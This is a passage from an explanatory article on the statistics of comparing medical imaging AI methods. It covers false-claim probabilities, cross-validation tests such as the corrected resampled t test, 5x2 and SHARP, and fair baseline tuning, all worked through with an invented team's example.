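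$$(p_1,\,p_2,\,1-p_1-p_2) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(x_1+1,\;x_2+1,\;n-x_1-x_2+2)$$

The probability of a false claim is the probability that *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂. For the invented team's 7 and 5, it is 0.29, half the two-sided mid-p value of 0.58. It is always exactly half, so the 5% limit that Christodoulou and colleagues use is equivalent to a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.

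Papers rarely report how often two methods are right about the same cases, so the researchers had to assume it. They ran five types of network on 12 medical datasets and found that two networks were both right on a median of 67% of cases. The assumption changes the answer. These are the possibilities for 87 and 85 patients right out of 100:

| Both right | Only the new method | Only the baseline | Both wrong | Probability of a false claim |
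|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0.29 |
| 83 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 0.23 |
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0.13 |

Two methods with these accuracies must both be right on at least 72 patients, so the assumed 67% is impossible. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 72%. This implies that the two methods never fail on the same patient, which is unrealistic because some patients are hard for every method. The main estimates are therefore probably too pessimistic for papers with high accuracies.

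The broad conclusion still holds, because the probability in the table stays well above 5% even if the two methods agree as often as possible. The median test set for classification had 500 images, and the median lead was one percentage point, or five images. The probability would fall below 5% only if the two methods disagreed on fewer than nine of the 500.

For segmentation, the calculation is a one-sided paired *t* test:

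$$P(\text{false claim}) = F_{n-1}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\mu_B-\hat\mu_A)}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}}\right)$$

Here *F* is the cumulative *t* distribution, the two μ̂ are the mean Dice scores of the winner A and the runner-up B, and *r* is the correlation between their scores on the same images. The median test set had 62 images and the median lead was 0.01. With these values and an SD of 0.2 for both methods, the probability of a false claim is about 0.36 at *r* = 0.44, 0.31 at *r* = 0.67 and 0.26 at *r* = 0.82. These values of *r* are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the correlations the researchers found among 19 methods in an earlier competition. They also had to estimate most of the SDs.

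| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with enough information for the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Test images needed to support a lead of 0.01 | about 4,000 | about 620 |

The percentages mean that most of the 43 and 131 papers lacked the evidence for what they claimed. They do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. If the probability of a false claim is 29%, there is still a 71% probability that the new method is better. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the upper and lower quartiles of agreement and reached the same conclusion.

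### Adding the luck of training

The calculation in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* covers only the choice of test patients. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added a run SD of 0.01, or one percentage point, for each method. They chose this value from published retraining studies, in which the run SD ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference becomes

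$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{patients}} + 0.01^2 + 0.01^2$$

With unlimited patients, the patient term disappears and the run terms remain. To bring the probability of a false claim below 5%, the lead must then exceed 1.645 × √2 × 0.01, or about 2.3 points. Averaging three runs of each method divides the run variance by three and lowers this to 1.3 points. The table gives the lead that a team would need if two methods disagreed on 12% of patients, as in the invented example:

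| Test patients | Patients' luck only | One run per method | Average of three runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 6.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

Random variation between training runs hardly matters when the test set has 100 patients, but it is nearly all that matters at 10,000. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that leads of about one point are likely to produce false claims whatever the size of the test set. Their conclusion holds for papers that train each method once and make a claim about the training method, but not for a hospital choosing between two finished models.

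The run SD of 0.01 is also a convenient middle value. If the SD were 0.002, the lead required with unlimited patients would be 0.5 points, and if it were 0.024, the lead would be 5.6 points. Holding the SD constant as the test set grows probably exaggerates the problem, and Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets.

### The smallest relevant difference

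With enough test cases, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a significant difference may be too small to matter. Hagmann and colleagues compared the best runs of two text-summarising programs, which scored 44.41 and 44.09 on a scale of 0 to 100. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the gap was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Before it sees the results, a team needs to decide the smallest difference that would matter for the clinical use. Knopov and Shvai treat this smallest relevant difference as the smallest one that would change a practical decision. They set their margin at 0.01 in AUROC because one training method was more complicated than the other, and a smaller gain would not justify the added complexity. They admit that they chose this margin only when they analysed the data, which a team planning a new study should avoid.

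In medicine, the decision also depends on which patients benefit. Suppose the new method corrects seven of the old method's errors but makes five new ones. If the seven are healthy people spared a false alarm and the five are patients whose cancer is now missed, few doctors would call it an improvement. It is often better to set one margin for sensitivity and another for specificity, and to run the paired comparison separately on the sick and the healthy patients.

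Suppose the invented team had decided that a gain of two points in accuracy would matter. Different intervals for the new method's advantage would then support different conclusions:

| 95% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 6.0 | Better by a relevant amount |
| 0.5 to 4.0 | Better, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| −1.2 to 1.4 | No relevant difference in either direction |
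| −5.0 to 9.0 | Undecided |

The last row is the team's actual result. The data are compatible with both a loss of five points and a gain of nine, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the new method "performs as well as" the baseline. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example of five studies that are each non-significant at p = 0.10 but give p = 0.01 when combined.

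Showing that two methods are practically equal takes at least as much data as showing that one is better. The team's 90% interval runs from −3.8 to 7.8 points, which is much too wide to show that the methods are within two points of each other. Even if two trained models were equally accurate and disagreed on 12% of patients, the team would need about 2,600 patients for an 80% chance of showing that the models are within that margin. If the paper prints the interval, readers who prefer a stricter or looser margin can apply their own.

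## Comparing methods by cross-validation when patients are few

The invented team can't recruit 2,600 more test patients. Suppose it has 500 patients and kept 100 for testing and the other 400 for training and tuning. With cross-validation, all 500 can serve as test patients.

### Plain, repeated and nested cross-validation

For five-fold cross-validation, the team randomly divides its patients into five folds of 100. All images of one patient must be in the same fold. The team trains both methods on four folds and tests them on the fifth, then repeats this from scratch until each fold has been the test set once. Each method produces five trained models, and each patient gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on that patient's data. Both methods must use the same folds so that the team can subtract their scores fold by fold.

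The result depends partly on which patients are assigned to the same fold. Repeated cross-validation reduces this effect by shuffling the patients into new folds for each round. Ten rounds of five folds require 50 trainings per method and give 50 differences between the methods.

Nested cross-validation is for methods that need tuning. If the team tries ten settings and reports the best average over the five folds, that average is too high, because the team used the same patients to choose the setting and to measure its performance. In nested cross-validation, the team chooses the setting by running a second, inner cross-validation within each set of 400 training patients, and uses the outer fold only for the final score. With ten settings and five inner folds, each outer fold takes 50 trainings to choose a setting and one more to train the final model, so a round takes 255 trainings instead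 of 5. A fair comparison also requires tuning the baselines this way.

Preprocessing can leak information in the same way. *Julearn* (Hamdan, More and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescaling every measurement with the mean and SD of the whole dataset before splitting it, which puts information about the test patients into the training data. The paper's software library, julearn, avoids this by repeating the preprocessing and tuning within each training set.

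### When a single test set is better

Cross-validation evaluates a training method rather than a trained model. The team trains five models, each on 400 of the 500 patients, but a hospital would probably install a sixth trained on all 500, which leaves no patients to test it on. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains that researchers with little data usually ask which algorithm tends to produce better models from datasets of about that size, because they cannot tell directly which of two trained models is better. Using cross-validation to answer that question assumes that the methods' relative performance is nearly the same with 400 training patients as with 500.

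A claim about one trained model or about other hospitals still needs a separate test set. A single test set is also the practical choice when there are many patients or when training takes a lot of computation. It also makes the statistics simpler, because McNemar's test and DeLong's test are then valid.

With few patients, however, the result can change a lot from one split to another. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore advise against using a single split for small samples. With the invented team's 100 test patients, the difference between two trained models had a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error would fall to 1.5 points with 500 independent test patients and the same rate of disagreement between the models.

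### Averaging AUROC over folds or pooling the predictions

For accuracy and equal folds, it makes no difference whether the team averages the five fold scores or counts the correct predictions for all 500 patients. For AUROC it does, because AUROC compares pairs of patients. In this small example, two models each score four patients:

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUROC |
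|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fold 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Both folds pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.75 |

Both models rank their own patients perfectly, so the average is 1.00. But the second model gives everyone lower scores, and in the pooled list its sick patients fall below the first model's healthy ones, so only 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. With five equal folds, four fifths of the pooled pairs contain patients scored by different models.

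A hospital would use one model for all its patients, so the average usually describes a method better than pooling does. But pooling reveals when a method's scores shift from one training run to the next, which matters if the hospital plans to apply the same cut-off after every retraining.

Averaging AUROCs across folds requires enough sick patients in each fold. If 50 of the team's 500 patients have the disease, each of five folds can have ten, but each of fifty folds would have only one. A fold with no sick patients has no AUROC. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every fold is a single patient, so the predictions from all folds have to be pooled, which can give absurd results. Suppose a useless model ignores the scan and outputs the share of sick patients in its training data. When the test patient is sick, 49 of the 499 training patients are sick, and when the test patient is healthy,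 50 are. Every sick patient therefore gets a slightly lower score than every healthy one, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Using a few large folds, each with the same share of sick patients, avoids this problem.

### Why the folds are not independent

Suppose the team runs ten rounds of five folds. The new method leads by 2.0 points on average, and the SD of the 50 differences is 3.5 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.5/√50 = 0.5 points, so *t* = 4.0 and p = 0.0002. This standard error is too small because the formula treats the 50 folds of 100 patients as 5,000 different patients, when the team has only 500 and has tested each of them ten times. Even 500 independent patients would give a standard error of about 1.5 points.

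A single round has the problem too, although it tests each patient only once. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 300 of their 400 patients. With ten folds, they share 400 of 450. Each test fold is also part of the training data whenever another fold is tested.

Dietterich illustrates the effect with a small cluster of unusual cases and a method, nearest neighbour, that gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. In a clinical example with two folds, all the patients with a rare form of the disease might land in one fold. The model trained on the other fold then has no examples of the rare form and misses it. The model trained on the fold with the rare cases may do badly too, because it can label some healthy patients as rare cases. If the rare cases are split evenly, both models do better, so the two scores rise and fall together.

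Let σ² be the variance of one fold's difference, and ρ the correlation between the differences in two folds, which this simple version takes to be the same for every pair. As with runs that share a training set, the variance of the mean of *J* differences is σ²/*J* + ρσ²(*J* − 1)/*J*. But here the correlation also hides part of σ². Differences that move together lie closer to one another, so their observed variance *s*² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the formula gives

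$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) \approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The usual formula, *s*²/*J*, leaves out the second term. That term does not shrink with more rounds, because more rounds don't add patients.

The fold scores from one round aren't enough to estimate ρ. They provide only a mean and a variance, but there are three unknowns: the true difference, σ² and ρ. If five fold scores have an SD of 3.5 points, the standard error of their mean would be 1.6 points if the correlation were zero, 2.3 if it were 0.2 and 3.8 if it were 0.5. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of this mean for every kind of data. They also confirmed in numerical experiments that naive estimates can be far too small.

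### How often the usual tests go wrong

Zeng and colleagues looked for this mistake in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 15. They found 1,875 studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation and compared models. Of these, 1,008 had no clear significance test or confidence interval for the comparison. Many others didn't test fold results or described their procedure too vaguely. Of the 210 remaining studies, which clearly described a test on fold results, 204 (97%) used one that assumes those results are independent, most often the paired *t* test or the Wilcoxon test.

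The share did not fall over time, and it was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or in studies that shared their code. Zeng and colleagues say they made the same mistake in their earlier papers. They blame a gap in training more than carelessness.

To measure the consequences, they needed pairs of methods that were equally good by design:

1. Draw a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases from a large dataset.
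2. Make two copies and shuffle the labels of the same share of cases in each, for example 10%, independently of the other copy.
3. Train the same algorithm on both copies, with the same folds, and test it on the correct labels.
4. Apply a significance test to the differences between the two.

They did this for 420 scenarios, usually 100 times each. The scenarios combined four datasets (handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways) with different sample sizes, shares of shuffled labels and ways of tuning. A valid test should find a difference in 5% of cases. These are the false positive rates they observed:

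| Data and test | 10 folds, one round | 10 folds, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 420 scenarios, paired *t* or Wilcoxon test on fold averages | about 19% | 77% |
| Metabolic pathways, paired *t* test on fold averages | 24% | 81% |
| Metabolic pathways, paired *t* test on individual cases | 38% | 84% |
| Forest types, paired *t* test on fold averages | 13% | 72% |
| Forest types, DeLong's test on individual cases | 21% | 77% |

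With one round, the false-positive rate was reliably above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios, and with 30 rounds in all of them. The rate approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows. Two methods that are equally good in general will almost always differ slightly on a particular group of patients. Each further round measures the same chance difference again, but the test wrongly counts it as new evidence. Repeating cross-validation is still good practice, because it makes the estimate more stable.

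The simple formula above gives similar false positive rates. With a correlation of 0.1 between folds, the paired *t* test should have a rate of about 15% after one round of ten folds and about 74% after 30 rounds.

The simulations are a limited guide to clinical deep learning because only one dataset is medical and the algorithms were simple ones, such as logistic regression. The two "methods" were also copies of the same algorithm, trained on labels with different errors. A copy whose errors happen to be harmless keeps that advantage in every fold, which might make the folds more strongly correlated than they would be for two different methods. But a second type of simulation also produced inflated rates for the usual tests, and the inflation comes from using the same patients repeatedly, which any cross-validation does.

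The survey by Zeng and colleagues shows that readers can't rely on the p-values in these 204 studies, but they stress that they are not claiming 97% of the studies have false results. The average score is still a valid estimate if no information has leaked from the test patients, even though the dependence between folds distorts the standard error. A large difference may remain significant with a better test, and the comparison of models may be only one part of a study's argument.

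### The corrected resampled *t* test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction. It assumes that the correlation between two folds equals the share of patients in each test fold, which is 0.2 for five folds. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) then becomes the number of test patients divided by the number of training patients, and the test is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}}$$

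where *J* is the number of fold differences. The team compares the result with a *t* distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten rounds of five folds, a mean difference of 2.0 and an SD of 3.5, the steps are:

1. The bracket is 1/50 + 100/400 = 0.27. The usual formula has only 1/50 = 0.02.
2. The standard error is √0.27 × 3.5 = 1.8 points, instead of 0.5.
3. The test statistic is 2.0/1.8 = 1.1, instead of 4.0.
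4. The p-value is 0.28, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points.

The correction divides *t* by √(0.27/0.02), or about 3.7. A reader can apply it to any published *t* value from a paired test on fold differences, since the factor depends only on the design:

| Design | Fold differences | Divide the usual *t* by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 folds, 1 round | 5 | 1.50 |
| 10 folds, 1 round | 10 | 1.45 |
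| 5 folds, 10 rounds | 50 | 3.67 |
| 10 folds, 10 rounds | 100 | 3.48 |
| 10 folds, 30 rounds | 300 | 5.86 |

This test's weakness is that it assumes a value for the correlation, which actually depends on the methods and the data. If the true correlation is higher than assumed, the test still gives too many false positives, and if it is lower, the test misses real differences. In the main simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten. In their second type of simulation, the test kept its false positive rate to 5%.

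The formula is also easy to misapply. It needs all 50 differences, but some researchers first average the folds within each round and enter only the ten round averages. Every round covers the same 500 patients, so these averages are much more strongly correlated than the formula assumes, and the false positive rate is high again.

Hamdan and colleagues built the corrected test into julearn and used it to compare three methods that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. In five rounds of five-fold cross-validation on 562 people, the mean errors were 5.30, 5.56 and 6.98 years. The best two methods clearly beat the third, but the difference between those two was not significant (p = 0.075). The correction divides *t* by 2.7 for this design, and without it that p-value would have been below 0.001.

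Alavi, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and quantum kernel methods for predicting skeletal muscle outcomes*, treated the folds as independent. They predicted muscle weight, force and quality in 213 mice, some of which had breathed cigarette smoke, as a model of chronic lung disease. The design was otherwise careful, with three rounds of five folds and all preprocessing and tuning kept inside the training data. But they compared the best methods with a Wilcoxon test on 15 matched fold results. A *t* test with this design would need its statistic divided by 2.2 to correct for the dependence between folds. One of their new methods had the lowest error for weight and quality, but the advantage was not significant after they adjusted for multiple tests, and they don't claim that it is better. That conclusion is safe because treating the folds as independent makes differences too easy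 to find, though for the same reason a significant result would have been weak evidence.

The same problem affects the "±" after a single method's score. In *A comparison of machine learning methods for survival analysis*, Spooner, Chen and colleagues (2020) predicted how long people would remain free of dementia. They repeated five-fold cross-validation five times and measured performance with the concordance index, which is similar to AUROC but applies to the time until an event. For 1,037 older people in Sydney, the SD across the 25 results was usually 0.05 to 0.06. Dividing 0.05 by √25 gives a standard error of 0.01, while the corrected formula gives 0.027. Spooner and colleagues report that many of the best models did not differ significantly, and recommend choosing among them by other qualities, such as ease of use.

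### The 5×2 test

Dietterich had earlier tried to weaken the dependence by changing the design. With two folds, the two training sets have no patients in common. The 5×2 test works like this:

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. Train both methods on the first half and test them on the second. Then swap the halves. This gives two differences, *d*₁ and *d*₂.
3. Calculate the variance of the two, which is *s*² = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)²/2.
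4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are five splits.
5. Divide the very first difference by the square root of the average of the five variances, and compare the result with a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The last step uses a single difference, although the mean of all ten would be a better estimate of the gap. In Dietterich's experiments, this mean was occasionally far off when folds were correlated, which produced very large *t* values. Using a single difference solved the problem.

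Suppose the invented team gets these differences, in percentage points, with 250 test patients each time:

| Split | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | *s*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.32 |

The average variance is 3.49, and its square root is 1.87. The first difference is 3.2, so *t* = 1.71 and p = 0.15. But the order of the splits is arbitrary. The p-value would be 0.09 if the difference of 4.0 had come first, and 1 if the difference of 0.0 had.

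Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed this dependence on irrelevant details and proposed using all ten differences:

$$F = \frac{\sum (d_1^2 + d_2^2)}{2\sum s^2} = \frac{57.6}{34.9} = 1.65$$

The sums run over the five splits. The team compares *F* to an *F* distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.30 whatever the order. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

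Neither version removes the dependence completely. The 5×2 *t* test assumes that the two differences from one split are independent, although each half of the data is used for training in one and for testing in the other. It also assumes that the five variances are independent, although all come from the same patients. Dietterich acknowledges that both assumptions are false and relies on simulations to show that the errors are small. He chose five splits because the false positive rate went up with fewer or more.

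Zeng and colleagues confirm that both versions keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. However, the *t* version detects few real differences, and its confidence intervals are too wide. Dietterich had recommended the *t* version for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, because it was slightly more powerful than McNemar's test and also measured the effect of the training data. These findings are compatible, since McNemar's test is not very powerful on a small held-out set either.

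### The split-half test (SHARP)

Zeng and colleagues propose a new design that makes it possible to estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. They call it SHARP, for "Split-HAlf RePeated":

1. Split the patients at random into halves A and B. The invented team would have 250 in each.
2. Run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of both methods within half A, and average the five differences between the methods. Do the same within half B.
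3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random halves, for example 60 times.
4. Average all 120 results. This is the estimated difference between the methods.
5. Estimate the variance σ² of a single half's result and the correlation ρ between results from different rounds, and use them to calculate the standard error.

The two halves of one round have no patients in common, for training or for testing, so their results are independent. The typical gap between them therefore shows how large σ² is. Results from different rounds are correlated because the halves overlap, and once σ² is known, the data also show how strongly. With *J* rounds, the variance of the overall average is

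$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Zeng and colleagues estimate σ² and ρ together, assuming that the methods are equally good and the results are normally distributed. They then divide the average difference by its standard error and compare this ratio with a normal distribution.

In the main simulations, the valid alternatives performed as follows. "Inflated" means that the false positive rate was significantly above 5%:

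| Test | Share of scenarios with an inflated rate | Power | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected *t*, 5 folds | 19% | slightly below SHARP | contain the true difference 95% of the time on average, but uneven across scenarios |
| 5×2 *t* test | very few | 28 points below SHARP | too wide |
| SHARP, 5 folds | very few | highest | contain the true difference 96% of the time |

In the second type of simulation, the corrected *t* test had about the same power as SHARP and kept its false-positive rate to 5%. So far the evidence for SHARP comes only from the team that devised it.

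A serious drawback of SHARP for small clinical datasets is that it trains each model on fewer patients. With 500 patients split into halves of 250, each model trains on 200, compared with 400 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. A large neural network may lose to a simple regression with 200 training patients and beat it with 400, so a sound result from SHARP may not hold for the larger training set. The 5×2 test, which trains on 250, has the same weakness. The problem is worse for rare diseases, because if 50 of the 500 patients are sick, each of SHARP's test folds has only about five of them.

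SHARP can also require too many trainings to be practical. Its sixty rounds, each with two halves and five folds, make 600 trainings per method before any tuning, compared with ten for the 5×2 test. If each training takes an hour and they run one at a time, SHARP would take 25 days per method, or 200 days for the team's eight methods.

Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP by default and the corrected *t* test when the sample is small. For the invented team, the better choice is the corrected test with ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which takes 50 trainings per method, each on 400 patients. Five folds are preferable to ten here because the test's assumption held more closely with five in the simulations.

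The resulting interval, −1.7 to 5.7 points, is about half as wide as the −5.0 to 9.0 from the team's single test set and three runs. It also reflects variation from training on different patients in each fold, which the earlier interval left out. The interval still includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether the two-point lead is real. If the methods keep disagreeing on 12% of patients, the team would need roughly 3,200 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. With a single split that reserves a fifth of the patients for testing, it would need nearly 12,000 and could compare only two particular trained models.

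## Giving every baseline equal conditions

Suppose the invented team tried fifty settings for its new method but ran the seven baselines with the settings in their published code. If the extra tuning is worth two points, the new method will lead by two points even when the methods are equally good. Significance tests can't correct this because they account for random error, and the advantage from tuning is a bias that stays the same size however many patients and runs the team adds. With 10,000 test patients and the same rate of disagreement, the two-point lead would be almost six standard errors from zero, even though tuning was its only cause.

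### Weak baselines in image segmentation

The outlining program nnU-Net, released in 2018, automatically configures a standard network, the U-Net, for each new dataset. Many later papers claimed that newer designs beat it. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retrained 19 methods on six datasets, with the same five folds and the same limit on computer memory. Most of the recent methods failed to beat the 2018 program. These are some of the Dice scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

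| Method | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs | Hours per training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
| Larger nnU-Net with residual connections | 88.17 | 89.41 | 35 |
| MedNeXt (convolutional) | 88.25 | 89.62 | 68 |
| SwinUNETR (Transformer) | 81.27 | 83.81 | 15 |
| U-Mamba | 86.22 | 89.13 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 85.98 | 89.04 | 24 |

The last two rows show how an unequal comparison can mislead. The U-Mamba paper credited its gains to Mamba layers, a recent design for processing long sequences. But the network also had residual connections (shortcuts past some of its layers), which the baseline lacked. When Isensee and colleagues removed the Mamba layers and kept everything else, no Dice score on the six datasets changed by more than 0.24 points.

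Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net themselves and ran many of its rivals with default settings, so the same criticism partly applies to them. On one fold of the kidney data, a network from a competing framework scored 83.7 with its defaults. With more training and larger image sections, it reached 87.8, above the original nnU-Net's 86.3, but needed about 247 hours of computation instead of 9.

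Later work mostly supports their warning. *U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 variants of the U-Net with the plain version. More than 80% of the variants brought no significant improvement on images from the datasets used for training, even though each ran with its own settings and any pretrained weights its developers had released. Gains were more often significant on images from other sources.

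In *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a team that includes Isensee trained nine popular Transformer designs under the same conditions as nnU-Net. nnU-Net outperformed all nine on one dataset and eight of them on another. The team then built its own Transformer, PrimusV2, which matched the best convolutional networks on nine datasets. New designs can therefore succeed, and their success is more convincing when the baseline is strong.

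### The same patients, images and pretraining

All methods need the same split, with each patient's images kept in one set. Public collections can break this rule unnoticed. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, searched 647 breast ultrasound images for near-duplicates and removed 114. A search for identical files would have missed nearly all of them. They also found that all 60 images in one colonoscopy test set appear in another, so good results on both sets are not independent evidence.

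Preprocessing has to match too. On heart scans, MedNeXt beat a larger nnU-Net by 92.65 to 91.69, but MedNeXt used a version of the scans with the same resolution in all three directions. When Isensee and colleagues gave nnU-Net scans like these, it scored 92.64. On a set of abdominal scans, the same change removed about half of MedNeXt's lead.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, the benchmark on pneumonia in children, includes a classifier that uses only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, and not the X-ray itself. In five-fold cross-validation on the official training images, its balanced accuracy was 0.992. On the official test images it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. Evidently, the healthy and sick children's training images had been processed differently. This doesn't prove that any neural network exploits the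 difference, but if a team pools all the images and splits them again, every method could exploit it.

Pretraining on other data can improve results more than a new architecture can. In tests by Isensee and colleagues, pretraining on a large collection of CT scans raised one network's score on kidney tumours from 85.84 to 88.32. *Nanopath* therefore allows entrants to start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, but not from one trained on pathology images. All entrants train on slides from the same public archive, with the same limits on data and computation. Its developers later dropped evaluation tasks that came entirely from that archive, because the models might have seen those slides in training.

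Two teams can also start from the same pretrained network and use it differently. One may freeze it and train only a final layer, while the other fine-tunes all its weights. The pneumonia benchmark tried both with eight networks. The balanced accuracies are for the fine-tuned versions:

| Network | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, threshold from validation data |
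|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.742 | 0.811 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.820 |
| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.809 |
| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.738 | 0.801 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.709 | 0.828 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.679 | 0.775 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.642 | 0.784 |

Fine-tuning changed the AUROC by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103. DenseNet-121 fell from second place to sixth although its AUROC stayed the same. A comparison between a fine-tuned new method and frozen baselines would therefore give little evidence about the architectures.

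The paper's headline figure for the differences between architectures is wrong or unexplained. It gives the range of AUROC across the eight fine-tuned networks as 0.026, but its results run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. The appendix repeats those results in two tables without resolving the discrepancy, so any conclusion that depends on the 0.026 is unreliable.

### Equal tuning budgets

Kutlusan and Li show how much the training recipe can matter. They trained a plain U-Net with nnU-Net's recipe, including its optimiser and heavy data augmentation, and got a Dice score of 0.74 on an external set of colonoscopy images. The published score for a very similar U-Net was about 0.51. A new method could therefore score 20 points above the published baseline and still score below their U-Net.

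They also nearly drew a false conclusion from poor training settings of their own. They adapted a pretrained network either by updating all its weights or by adding small trainable components (LoRA). In an early experiment with 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and one learning rate for the whole network, updating all the weights looked clearly worse. With a better schedule, the two methods differed by at most 0.013 in Dice on five test sets.

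Every method should get the same opportunity for tuning, rather than the same settings, because a learning rate that suits one network may make another perform badly. *LightMIS* (2026), which compares lightweight segmentation networks under one protocol, acknowledges that such a protocol is "not necessarily fair to all architectures".

A team can give every model the same number of settings to try or the same amount of computing time. The first option gives slow models more computing time, while the second lets fast models try more settings. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), which compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables, limited both. Each tuned model could try up to 100 settings besides its default, within six hours per search or two hours per cross-validation fold. The researchers note that equal time does not mean equally thorough searches, and they report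 how many settings each model tried.

A formal budget also leaves out the months developers spend adjusting their own method before the counted search begins. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call one form of this "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher repeatedly changes the method after seeing its cross-validation score, until the test folds have in effect become validation data. They cite a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance results on random data. Isensee and colleagues recommend developing a method on one group of datasets and comparing it with baselines on another.

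When there are few validation patients, tuning can also select a setting that has the best validation score but does worse on new patients than one found earlier in the search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that, when this happened, the loss in performance was roughly 40% smaller with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set. The loss was also smaller on larger datasets. This is a reason for the invented team to tune every method by cross-validation within its 400 training and tuning patients.

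### Thresholds and stopping points

Most classifiers output a score, and a threshold turns it into a diagnosis. In the pneumonia benchmark, replacing the usual threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation data raised balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. Tuning the threshold for only one model can also reverse a ranking. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, ViT-B/16 scores 0.742 and ResNet-50 scores 0.709. If only ResNet-50 gets a tuned threshold, its score rises to 0.828, above ViT-B/16's 0.742.

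Choosing the threshold on the test labels would have added another 0.083 on average. The researchers calculated this only to show how poorly the validation threshold worked on the official test images, which differ measurably from the training images. Reporting results with a threshold chosen on the test labels would overstate how well the program works in practice, and the comparison would be unfair unless the baselines had the same advantage.

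Teams should also use validation data to decide when to stop training. A team that checks test accuracy after each epoch and reports the highest value has used the test data to choose among as many models as there were epochs. Each method should also have enough time to learn. Kutlusan and Li compared a small and a large version of LoRA on breast ultrasound images from another hospital. The large version's Dice score was 0.030 higher after 20 epochs but only 0.001 higher after 40, because the small version had just been learning more slowly.

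### What choosing on the test set adds

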